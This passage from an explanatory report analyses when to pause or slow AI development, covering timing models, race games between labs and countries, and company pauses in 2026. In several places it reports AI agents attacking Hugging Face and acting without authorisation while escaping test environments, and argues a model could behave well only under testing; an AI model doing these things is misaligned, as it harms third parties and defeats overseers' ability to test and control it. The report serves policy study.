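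In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after the system exists but before it is fully used lasts months or a few years. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, it is often best to do so, because an extra year of development improves safety less than a year spent with the real system. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before using it fully. Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023 on similar reasoning about the models of that time.

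The case for hurrying depends on that burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes without demonstrating. It also depends on somebody being able to stop at the crucial moment, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for that. The pause is also unsafe, because a more capable system could cause a disaster while researchers were still studying it. Bostrom's models assume that a system does no harm until launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

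The danger of waiting could also change during the pause. It would rise if systems just short of superintelligence made bioweapons or wars more likely, though doubling the yearly death rate only modestly shortens the pauses Bostrom calculates. An effective treatment for ageing would make waiting much safer. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and people could then wait 50 years with about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years carries today.

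### The rule behind the models

A simpler rule explains most of these results. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch at time t ends in catastrophe, and let h be the background risk, the yearly chance of death or disaster from other causes. Suppose that all that matters is getting through to a safe launch. The chance of doing so is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)),

where the first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Taking the logarithm gives −ht + ln(1 − p), and its rate of change is −h − p′/(1 − p). (The term p′ is negative while the risk is falling.) Waiting therefore pays as long as

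−p′/(1 − p) > h.

Delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background risk, h. If the AI risk falls at a steady rate r, delay remains worthwhile until that risk reaches h/(h + r). Bostrom's stopping point differs only by a small correction, because the years before launch also have value in his model.

Suppose that the AI risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. At first, waiting improves the chance of a safe launch by 0.10 × 0.20/0.80 = 2.5% a year. At a rate of 1%, the improvement is only 0.25% a year. The best delay then depends on h:

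| Background risk per year | What it measures | Best delay if AI risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if AI risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Catastrophe for civilization | About 30 years | About 79 years |
| 0.75% | Death of a person alive today, from yearly deaths | About 10.5 years | None |
| 2.5% | Death of a person alive today, from 40 years of life left | None | None |

Carlsmith's 0.1% corresponds to about a 10% chance per century of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, a figure he rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. His 0.75% is roughly 60 million deaths a year divided by 8 billion people. Bostrom's 2.5% is one divided by 40.

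Carlsmith suspects that 2.5% is far too high but says he hasn't fully worked out why the figures differ. Much of the difference probably comes from treating the risk of death as constant, when it rises steeply with age. A constant 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Both figures can be consistent with 40 years of remaining life, because today's population will die slowly at first and much faster later. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's figure is much more accurate. Over several decades, the risk rises to Bostrom's figure and then exceeds it, so the 10.5 years in the table is somewhat too long.

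Most of the gain also comes early. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, a ten-year delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 92%, and a 30-year delay raises it to its maximum of 96%. If the AI risk falls by only 1% a year, the full 79-year delay raises the chance from 80% to 84%. Nobody can forecast safety research that far ahead, so the 79-year figure means little more than "a long time".

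Carlsmith uses a rougher version of the rule. He says another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, which he thinks would be quite easy for at least the first few years. He adds that a safe superintelligence might not remove the other dangers straight away. In that case, h should include only the background risk that the superintelligence would remove, so a smaller cut in AI risk would justify the delay.

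### Earlier models of the same trade-off

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, made this comparison well before 2026 in a model of extinction risk between 2015 and 2100. The model used figures from a conference whose median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the period, they come to about 0.16 points a year. Getting AI a year earlier would then lower total risk only if it raised the risk from AI by less than that, or about 3% of the original 5 points.

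*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a more general account, concluding that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks. This is a useful first approximation, but the case for delay ultimately depends on how fast the AI risk falls. If that risk were very high but no amount of work could reduce it, civilization would have no reason to wait, because waiting would not make AI any safer.

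Binder (2021) gives a minimal model of the trade-off. As Bostrom summarises it, the model weighs "state" risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable, against the one-off "transition" risk of creating superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk, which is the rule derived above. The rule gives different answers for individuals and for civilization. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, someone who cares only about their own survival and faces Carlsmith's background risk of 0.75% a year would launch once the AI risk had fallen to about 7%, whereas the right level for civilization is about 1%.

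In Jones (2024), as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate far more total risk. Longer lives have the same effect in Bostrom's models, so much of the case for accepting high risks depends on AI's medical benefits.

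### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom's models count the deaths of people alive when humanity goes extinct, but not the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people "a morally glaring omission". From the standpoint of all future generations, the relevant background risk is nearer 0.1% than 2.5%, because humanity goes on when individuals die during a delay. Using the lower figure changes the best delay in the worked example from zero to 30 years.

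Bostrom doesn't deny this. He presents concern for existing people as one perspective among several and leaves the analysis of future generations' interests to later work. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be best for future generations if they lower existential risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls that reply "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the half of the analysis that favours speed when the other half might come too late to matter. This complaint is about priorities and doesn't show a mistake in the calculations. It still has some force, because Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy and then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. Someone who gave future generations substantial weight might well want to go slowly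 at both stages.

There are reasons to hold the opposite view. Many people think they owe much more to the living than to people who may never exist, and a parent with a fatal illness has an obvious reason to want a cure soon. Choosing between these views is a moral question that estimates of AI risk can't settle.

### Who gains and who dies

An average life expectancy can hide a very unequal result. Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe in his models can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A 50% chance that everybody dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of half the population. Anyone who cares about the future should find the 50% chance of extinction worse because it might leave no survivors, even though most people would regard the certain death of half the population as mass murder.

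The benefits could be just as uneven. Suppose only one person in ten received the 1,400-year life and the rest kept their ordinary 40 years. If AI risk fell by 10% a year, the risk level at which launching becomes best would drop only from 18.6% to 14.8%. Nine people in ten would then face a 14.8% chance of death and gain nothing.

Bostrom compares how different groups would fare. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch suits them better than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, therefore makes the best launch date earlier. He also considers giving priority to the young, on the grounds that a life of about 70 years is already full. This would lengthen the delay considerably, but he rejects it because a rejuvenated old person would have as much to live for as anyone else.

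These points about when each group would want a launch are reasonable, but they assume that everybody shares in its benefits. Poor people do have more to gain from a cure for ageing if they can get it.

### Whether people want what the model maximises

Haggstrom doubts that many people would accept any such gamble. He expects that most would refuse a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Carlsmith argues that if the models described people's interests correctly, people should be obsessed with surviving until safe superintelligence arrives. They clearly are not, and he doesn't think this is obviously a mistake.

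Bostrom agrees that people care about others, but argues that these concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. To show that old people value living longer, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But those patients were choosing about a single year of their own lives, so the study is weak evidence about whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for a chance of living for centuries.

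The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon normally operates on a patient who has agreed to the risk, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who hadn't agreed. Haggstrom accepts that requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He faults Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. The objection is strong, and better estimates of risk wouldn't remove it, because people may want a say in a gamble even when the odds are good.

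### Safety work does not happen by itself

In the timing models, the AI risk falls because time passes. In reality it falls because people do research, and how fast it falls depends on the money, staff and computing power they get. A delay during which nobody did safety research would add background risk and achieve nothing. Conversely, a developer that moved half its researchers to alignment might lower the risk faster without any delay. At a background risk of 0.75% and a starting AI risk of 20%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year and more than ten years if it falls by 10%. Investment in safety can therefore make a delay worthwhile that otherwise would not be. (Evidence on how fast such work goes is in "The argument that failing to press for restraint is itself a risk".)

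Bostrom partly answers this objection with a model in which the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker uses the result to revise their estimate of the risk, then either launches the system or continues the safety work.

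Under this policy, the launch date depends on test results instead of being fixed in advance. If tests keep going well, the launch usually comes within a year or two, and if they keep going badly, it comes later. Bostrom finds that testing always raises the expected value of the outcome, but he admits that his tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He also stresses that tests help only if decision-makers act on the results.

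The model still overstates how much the tests reveal, because it assumes that a dangerous system fails them in proportion to its danger. A system that could tell tests from real use, as some current AI systems can, might behave well only during tests and pass them all, and each pass would make the decision-maker more confident that it was safe.

### Why neither a ban nor an immediate launch follows

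The world without superintelligence isn't safe either, so a risk of extinction from AI doesn't automatically justify a ban, although some advocates of restraint say that any such risk does. Under the rule, even with a low background risk to civilization of 0.1% a year, an AI risk that starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of little more than a month.

Carlsmith likewise warns against very high standards for resuming development, such as a formal proof of safety. In the example where AI risk starts at 20%, the best time to resume is after 30 years, when that risk is about 1%. Waiting until it falls to 0.1% would take another 23 years and lower the chance of survival from 96.1% to 94.7%.

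A permanent ban is best in these models only if the risk is extremely high and hardly ever falls, or if people discount the future heavily. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban with no time limit, seem to want superintelligence eventually. They would first use genetic engineering to produce much more intelligent researchers, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. A delay that long is hard to justify for people alive today on Bostrom's figures, but it could easily be worth it for civilization if it greatly reduced risk.

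The case for launching at once is no stronger. It requires that AI risk is low, that safety work barely reduces it, or that we count only people alive today and assume a high background risk. Nobody knows how fast AI risk would fall, and for short delays that uncertainty favours waiting. With a starting AI risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.75% a year, Carlsmith's figure for individuals, a five-year delay raises the chance of survival by 4.6 percentage points if AI risk falls by 10% a year and lowers it by 2 points if it falls by 1%. Delay is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks the faster rate is at least 31% likely. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the figure for civilization, delay helps at either rate. Bostrom's 2.5% makes delay harmful at both rates, by 2.5 and 8.5 points, but that figure overstates how many people would die in those five years.

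These comparisons assume that everybody observes the delay and that it ends when it should. Bostrom himself lists many ways a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The section "Ways restraint could increase risk" covers these.

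## Whether rivals would hold back if others did

The timing models assume a single decision-maker, but each developer actually chooses its pace while its rivals choose theirs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their position in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also said that competition stops any one lab from slowing down alone. If this is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint will collapse unless somebody enforces it. But the same facts fit the stag hunt, a game that offers more hope for restraint.

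### Two games that look alike

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by betraying him. So both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should go for the stag if he trusts his partner to do the same, and chase a rabbit if he expects his partner to chase one.

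Players can end up with the worse result in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but the games differ in how a player would act if he were sure the other would cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma he would cheat, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to change his mind. In a stag hunt he would cooperate too, so the agreement mainly has to reassure him about the other side. A lab that says it can't slow down alone could be in either game. It would be more revealing to know whether the lab would still race if all its rivals had verifiably stopped.

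### What beliefs do to the payoffs

Carlsmith shows how the AI race could be a stag hunt. In his example, a country believes that extinction is 50% likely if it alone rushes to superintelligence, 60% likely if only its rival does, and 10% likely if neither does. Suppose the country values leading the world order at 1, sharing the lead at 0.75, its rival leading at 0.5, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

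If both hold back, the country's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The table compares this with the other outcomes and with the payoffs for a sceptic who has the same values but puts the risk at only 5% from rushing and 1% from joint restraint.

| Outcome | Worried country | Sceptical country |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.743 |
| It rushes alone | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.713 |
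| It holds back alone | 0.2 | 0.475 |

The worried country does best by copying its rival. If the rival sees things the same way, two outcomes are stable, one where both hold back and one where both rush, because neither country gains by changing course alone. If the worried country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) and rushing is worth 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above about 46%.

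Two equally frightened countries could therefore reach either result, depending on what each expects of the other. Carlsmith warns that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces its opponent will obviously cheat, and prepares to race, gives the opponent a good reason to race too.

The sceptic faces a real prisoner's dilemma, since rushing gives it a higher expected value whatever the rival does. It would still slightly prefer joint restraint to a race (0.743 against 0.713), so it might sign an enforceable treaty if the burdens were very small. A leader who saw no risk would get 0.75 from either outcome and have no reason to sign. Carlsmith points out that such a leader fits neither game, because he doesn't want the cooperative outcome.

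Suppose the worried country knows that it faces the sceptic. The sceptic will rush, so the worried country should rush too, even though it believes that a race is 55% likely to end in extinction. One side's disbelief is enough to cause a race, so evidence that persuades both governments of the danger could matter as much as the wording of a treaty. So could evidence that shows each government that the other has been persuaded.

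These results also depend on how much a country dislikes losing. If joint restraint carries a 1% risk of extinction, the values above make the game a stag hunt only when rushing carries a risk of more than about 26%. Many people who worry about AI put the risk lower than that. But for someone who values a rival-led order at 0.9 and a shared one at 0.95, the threshold is only about 6%. Two advisers who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree about whether their country is in a stag hunt, because one of them thinks a rival-led order would be worse than the other does.

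### Grace's case against the arms-race picture

Carlsmith takes this argument mainly from Katja Grace, and also cites a 2019 discussion by Askell and others of cooperation between developers. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs one unit and a side with more weapons takes all ten units of the other's property, so each side should build whatever the other does. Grace then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. In that "suicide race", a rival's existence is no reason to build.

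Her third version assumes a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. A side that builds alone can expect to lose 1 unit, and neither side loses anything if both hold back. If the other side builds, a side loses 6 units by building too and 10 by holding back, so the game is a stag hunt. With her payoffs, the game is an arms race when destruction is less than 45% likely and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the other side does. Grace stresses that the figures are invented, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss from extinction would lower the first threshold but leave the second unchanged, because once a rival builds, a side faces the same risk of that loss whether or not it builds too.

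*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later forum post, gives a formula for the first threshold. If W is how good winning would be and D is how bad losing control of the AI would be, both compared with a world in which nobody builds it, the race is a stag hunt whenever the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). The post responds to Hunter Ash's argument that a deal makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash is right if doom is only as bad as winning is good, but if doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

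The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to a rival, and the post counts that as another answer to Ash. His worry still matters, because the worse losing would be, the surer a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose that doom is 20% likely and nine times as bad as winning is good, and that both sides have an even chance in a race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% sure, so an agreement is harder to reach but still possible.

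Grace argues that slowing down can be the better choice even when the rival keeps racing. In one of her models, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is somewhat more likely than the player to misuse a victory. If the player works only on safety, they give up any chance of being first, but half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. The player still does best by working only on safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely.

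This depends heavily on the rival using the research. In the earlier example, a country that held back alone would have to cut its rival's extinction risk from 60% to below 30% before holding back beat rushing. That is a lot to expect from published papers, though it is more plausible when the rival wants to be careful but lacks the methods.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) answers the objection that AI companies are plainly racing and say so. It argues that their behaviour shows what they believe, but not that going fast serves even their selfish interests. Writing in *Time*, Grace adds that one side in an arms race can at least get ahead and win, whereas the winner of this race might be the AI. She also argues that if, as is often said, only fear of China stops the United States from restraining its companies, China could propose a joint slowdown and expect a good reception.

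### How a race wears down safety

So far each player has either rushed or held back, but a developer can also give up a little safety at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race between several teams. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

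A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that the n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety is μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams mean less safety, and so does more enmity. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

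| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity among five teams that know nothing about capabilities cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team's capability is public, the leader's margin over the second team limits how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its chance of success is then just below s − Δ too. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster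 to stay in front.

Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

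Secrecy is not generally safer, because it makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, and a stag hunt depends on trust. An agreement would ideally show competitors that their rivals are holding back, which reassures them in a stag hunt, without showing how strong those rivals are, which creates the danger in the Armstrong model. Published test scores do roughly the opposite, since they show how close the competitors are and reveal little about how careful they have been.

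### Leaders and followers

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team with full enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, drops that assumption. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that "pauses" runs no such risk but gives up some speed. Two of the preprint's authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

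The result depends on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. If neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, the formulas give three ranges. When losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world. Above 8.9 times, each holds back whatever the other does.

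This changes if one state has a lead slightly larger than the speed a state gains by racing. The leader then holds back, even against a racing rival, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower doesn't hold back until losing control is 3.6 times as bad. Between those two values, the leader is cautious but the follower gambles on overtaking it. A large lead therefore gives the country in front more room for caution, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it can also make the country behind more reckless.

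In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win the race, with perfect safety. The model therefore describes careful development better than a complete stop, although they present their result as support for a moratorium. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but they rely mostly on open letters, opinion polls, and summits and safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of what a head of government would give up.

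*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an analysis from the American research organisation RAND, presents the opposing case. It shows how two countries can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave. The analysis assumes that exactly one country will build AI able to replace human thinking in most work, which rules out an outcome where nobody builds it. Even so, it finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks of acceleration exceed the benefits of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly suggests that adding cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation. So the two camps mostly agree about the logic, but disagree about how dangerous AI is, how much a lead is worth, and what governments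 believe about both.

### Making promises believable

A country may refuse to slow down because it fears what a victorious rival would do to it. The rival can reduce that fear by promising not to abuse a victory. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could make such a promise credible. By "restraint" they mean not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, not slowing AI development. Their main aim is to prevent a war that a rival might start before it was too late, but the same reassurance would also help with a slowdown. In the example based on Carlsmith's figures, if the value of a rival-led order rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the confidence a country needs before holding back falls from 46% to 39%.

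A state's promise to hold back is weak evidence that it will, because an aggressive state would make the same promise. A costly signal is stronger evidence if an aggressive state would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops, for example, is a costly signal that a government cares enough about a dispute to spend money and take risks over it.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why such signals work badly here. The first is the "power shift" problem. A country's good behaviour while others can still punish it is weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could stop it. A sum that looks enormous today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The second is the "type shift" problem, which is that intentions change. An election can replace a peaceful government, and a leader who sincerely doesn't want to dominate other countries may start to want to once it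 becomes possible.

A public commitment restrains a government by exposing it to punishment if it breaks its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain. Other countries usually punish bad faith in their later dealings, but a state with permanent dominance would have little to fear from that. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it.

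Patell and Guest see more promise in measures that change what a government can do or gain. They use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it very difficult or impossible to destroy a rival. Their options include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how models should behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. Some of the stronger options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, and the sacrifices needed to convince a rival may be too great for a measure to pass at home.

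Partial reassurance may still be enough. These measures will probably fail if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it against that rival. But a real government would be unsure of both, and unsure whether such power is even technically possible. It might also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

Similar reasoning applies to promises to slow down. A company that secretly plans to race loses nothing by giving a speech in favour of pacing. It loses something by delaying a training run, but it might do so anyway if it needed the weeks for security work. Rivals should find it more convincing when a company takes steps that would ruin a plan to race, such as giving up chips or letting outsiders watch how it uses them.

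### More players, secret research and the value of a lead

Trust is harder with more players. Suppose one racer is enough to undo everyone else's restraint, and a developer needs the same 46% confidence as before that this won't happen. With five rivals who decide independently, it has to think each is about 86% likely to hold back. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional states to make a joint pause less stable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, and a national law could have a similar effect because it binds all the companies in a country at once. But governments aren't single players either, since a president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a policy that serves the country over twenty years.

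Secret defection is a harder problem, even for countries that would honour a deal if they trusted each other. Carlsmith worries that governments could agree to limit chips and still race to find better algorithms, which are much easier to hide. Each might wish that all such research would stop, but continue its own because it assumes that the others are continuing theirs. This could happen even if every government feared extinction, provided that each thought its own project was the safer one. The hidden race would also limit how long the open agreement could last, and a country that expects an agreement to fail has a reason to leave early. (Means of detecting defection come up in "An international agreement and how it could be checked".)

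The most serious objection is that rivals may see too much to gain from racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that being months behind could mean being permanently left behind. If so, evidence that AI is powerful makes racing both more attractive and more frightening. Losing such a lead to an authoritarian state could do more harm than a modest reduction in AI risk would prevent (see "Ways restraint could increase risk").

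But countries might also go to war over a prize that large. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race to build it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining democracy at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts Aschenbrenner's apparent assumption that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without launching a preventive war, and adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. Either danger makes winning worth less. If an attempt to win had a one-in-five chance of ending in a ruinous war, rushing alone in the earlier example would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.5. The worried country would then do better to hold back if it thought its rival was at least 27% likely to do the same.

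## Restraint by one company or one country

A developer can hold back without waiting for its rivals in two ways. It can use its lead to pause for safety work and resume before anyone overtakes it, or it can stop competing and let others finish first. How much either option achieves depends mainly on how far apart the competitors are, and in late 2026 they are close.

### How much time a lead buys

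Amodei says the leads are "rarely more" than a few months between American labs and six to twelve months over Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports, so the usual lead is smaller. thezvi thinks America's lead over China is larger, especially if the worry is that China would catch up and then push the frontier forward itself. Chinese developers now make most of the strongest open models, whose weights anyone can download, so six to twelve months is also a rough guess at how far open models trail closed ones.

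A lab that is three months ahead of its nearest rival can pause capabilities work for two months, put its researchers on alignment and security, and resume still a month ahead. But it has to know how big its lead is, and the best evidence, the rival's unreleased models, is secret. If it overestimates its lead and pauses too long, the rival overtakes it.

If the same lab leaves the race, its rival reaches the present frontier three months later and continues from there. The delay is roughly the same as if the lab had used up its whole lead, but a different company is now in front. Leaving may slow progress a little more than that, because the others lose a competitor to chase, or a little less, if they hire its staff and rent its chips.

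Under the timing models, if AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a three-month delay cuts it by about half a percentage point. A company that leaves the race would then do net harm if the company that takes its place is more than half a point more likely to cause a catastrophe. But the effect on others could outweigh that harm. A one-in-four chance that leaving prompts everyone to stop for a year would cut the risk by about another half point, so the case for leaving depends largely on the example it sets.

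A country can hold back longer than any of its companies can alone, because its lead over foreign rivals is longer than a company's lead over domestic ones. But the companies can use that extra time only if they all slow down together, which is the main practical argument for a national rule.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the reasoning that a lead is what gives a company time to pause. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a newsletter sharply critical of the company, called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep.

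Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held back several times that year:

| When | Company | What stopped | For how long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | About four months | That no general release took place |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Only the company's own account |
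| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Only the company's own account |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated | Only the company's own account |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | That no release took place |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A statement in its share prospectus |
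| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Nothing so far |

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the clearest example of a company giving up part of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the decision had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The newsletter also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so holding back the release did not keep the model entirely inside the company.

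The summer pauses followed accidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes its slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a similar step after two incidents. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It had continued to treat the test as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet.

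Both companies used some of the time to build tools that interrupt an agent when it seems to be breaking out of its test environment. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security since April. These are real improvements, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and neither pause was predictable or verifiable.

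The September pause is harder to assess. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it came at a "real competitive cost", but gives no end date, and without one outsiders can't estimate how far the pause set OpenAI back. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 tier to preserve capacity. Because of that shortage, pausing training may have set OpenAI back less than its claim suggests. By 22 November OpenAI was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 and for a stronger internal model, though it may have trained both before the pause.

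Also in September, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because the model did worse on safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). People hope safety tests will produce this kind of restraint, in which a bad result stops a release. Whether the decision restrained capabilities depends on what OpenAI does with the model internally.

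Anthropic's delay to pretraining differs because, by the company's account, no accident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) dates the announcement to 30 November. The company says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and to move sensitive training onto isolated clusters, where the weights would be harder to steal. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

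Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and only Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin. Tech Trenches makes this objection but also supplies the best evidence against it. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already said the company had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the newsletter accepts that something in the schedule changed. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the same prospectus says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The prospectus therefore warns investors not to treat the essays as a schedule.

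### Did the others slow down?

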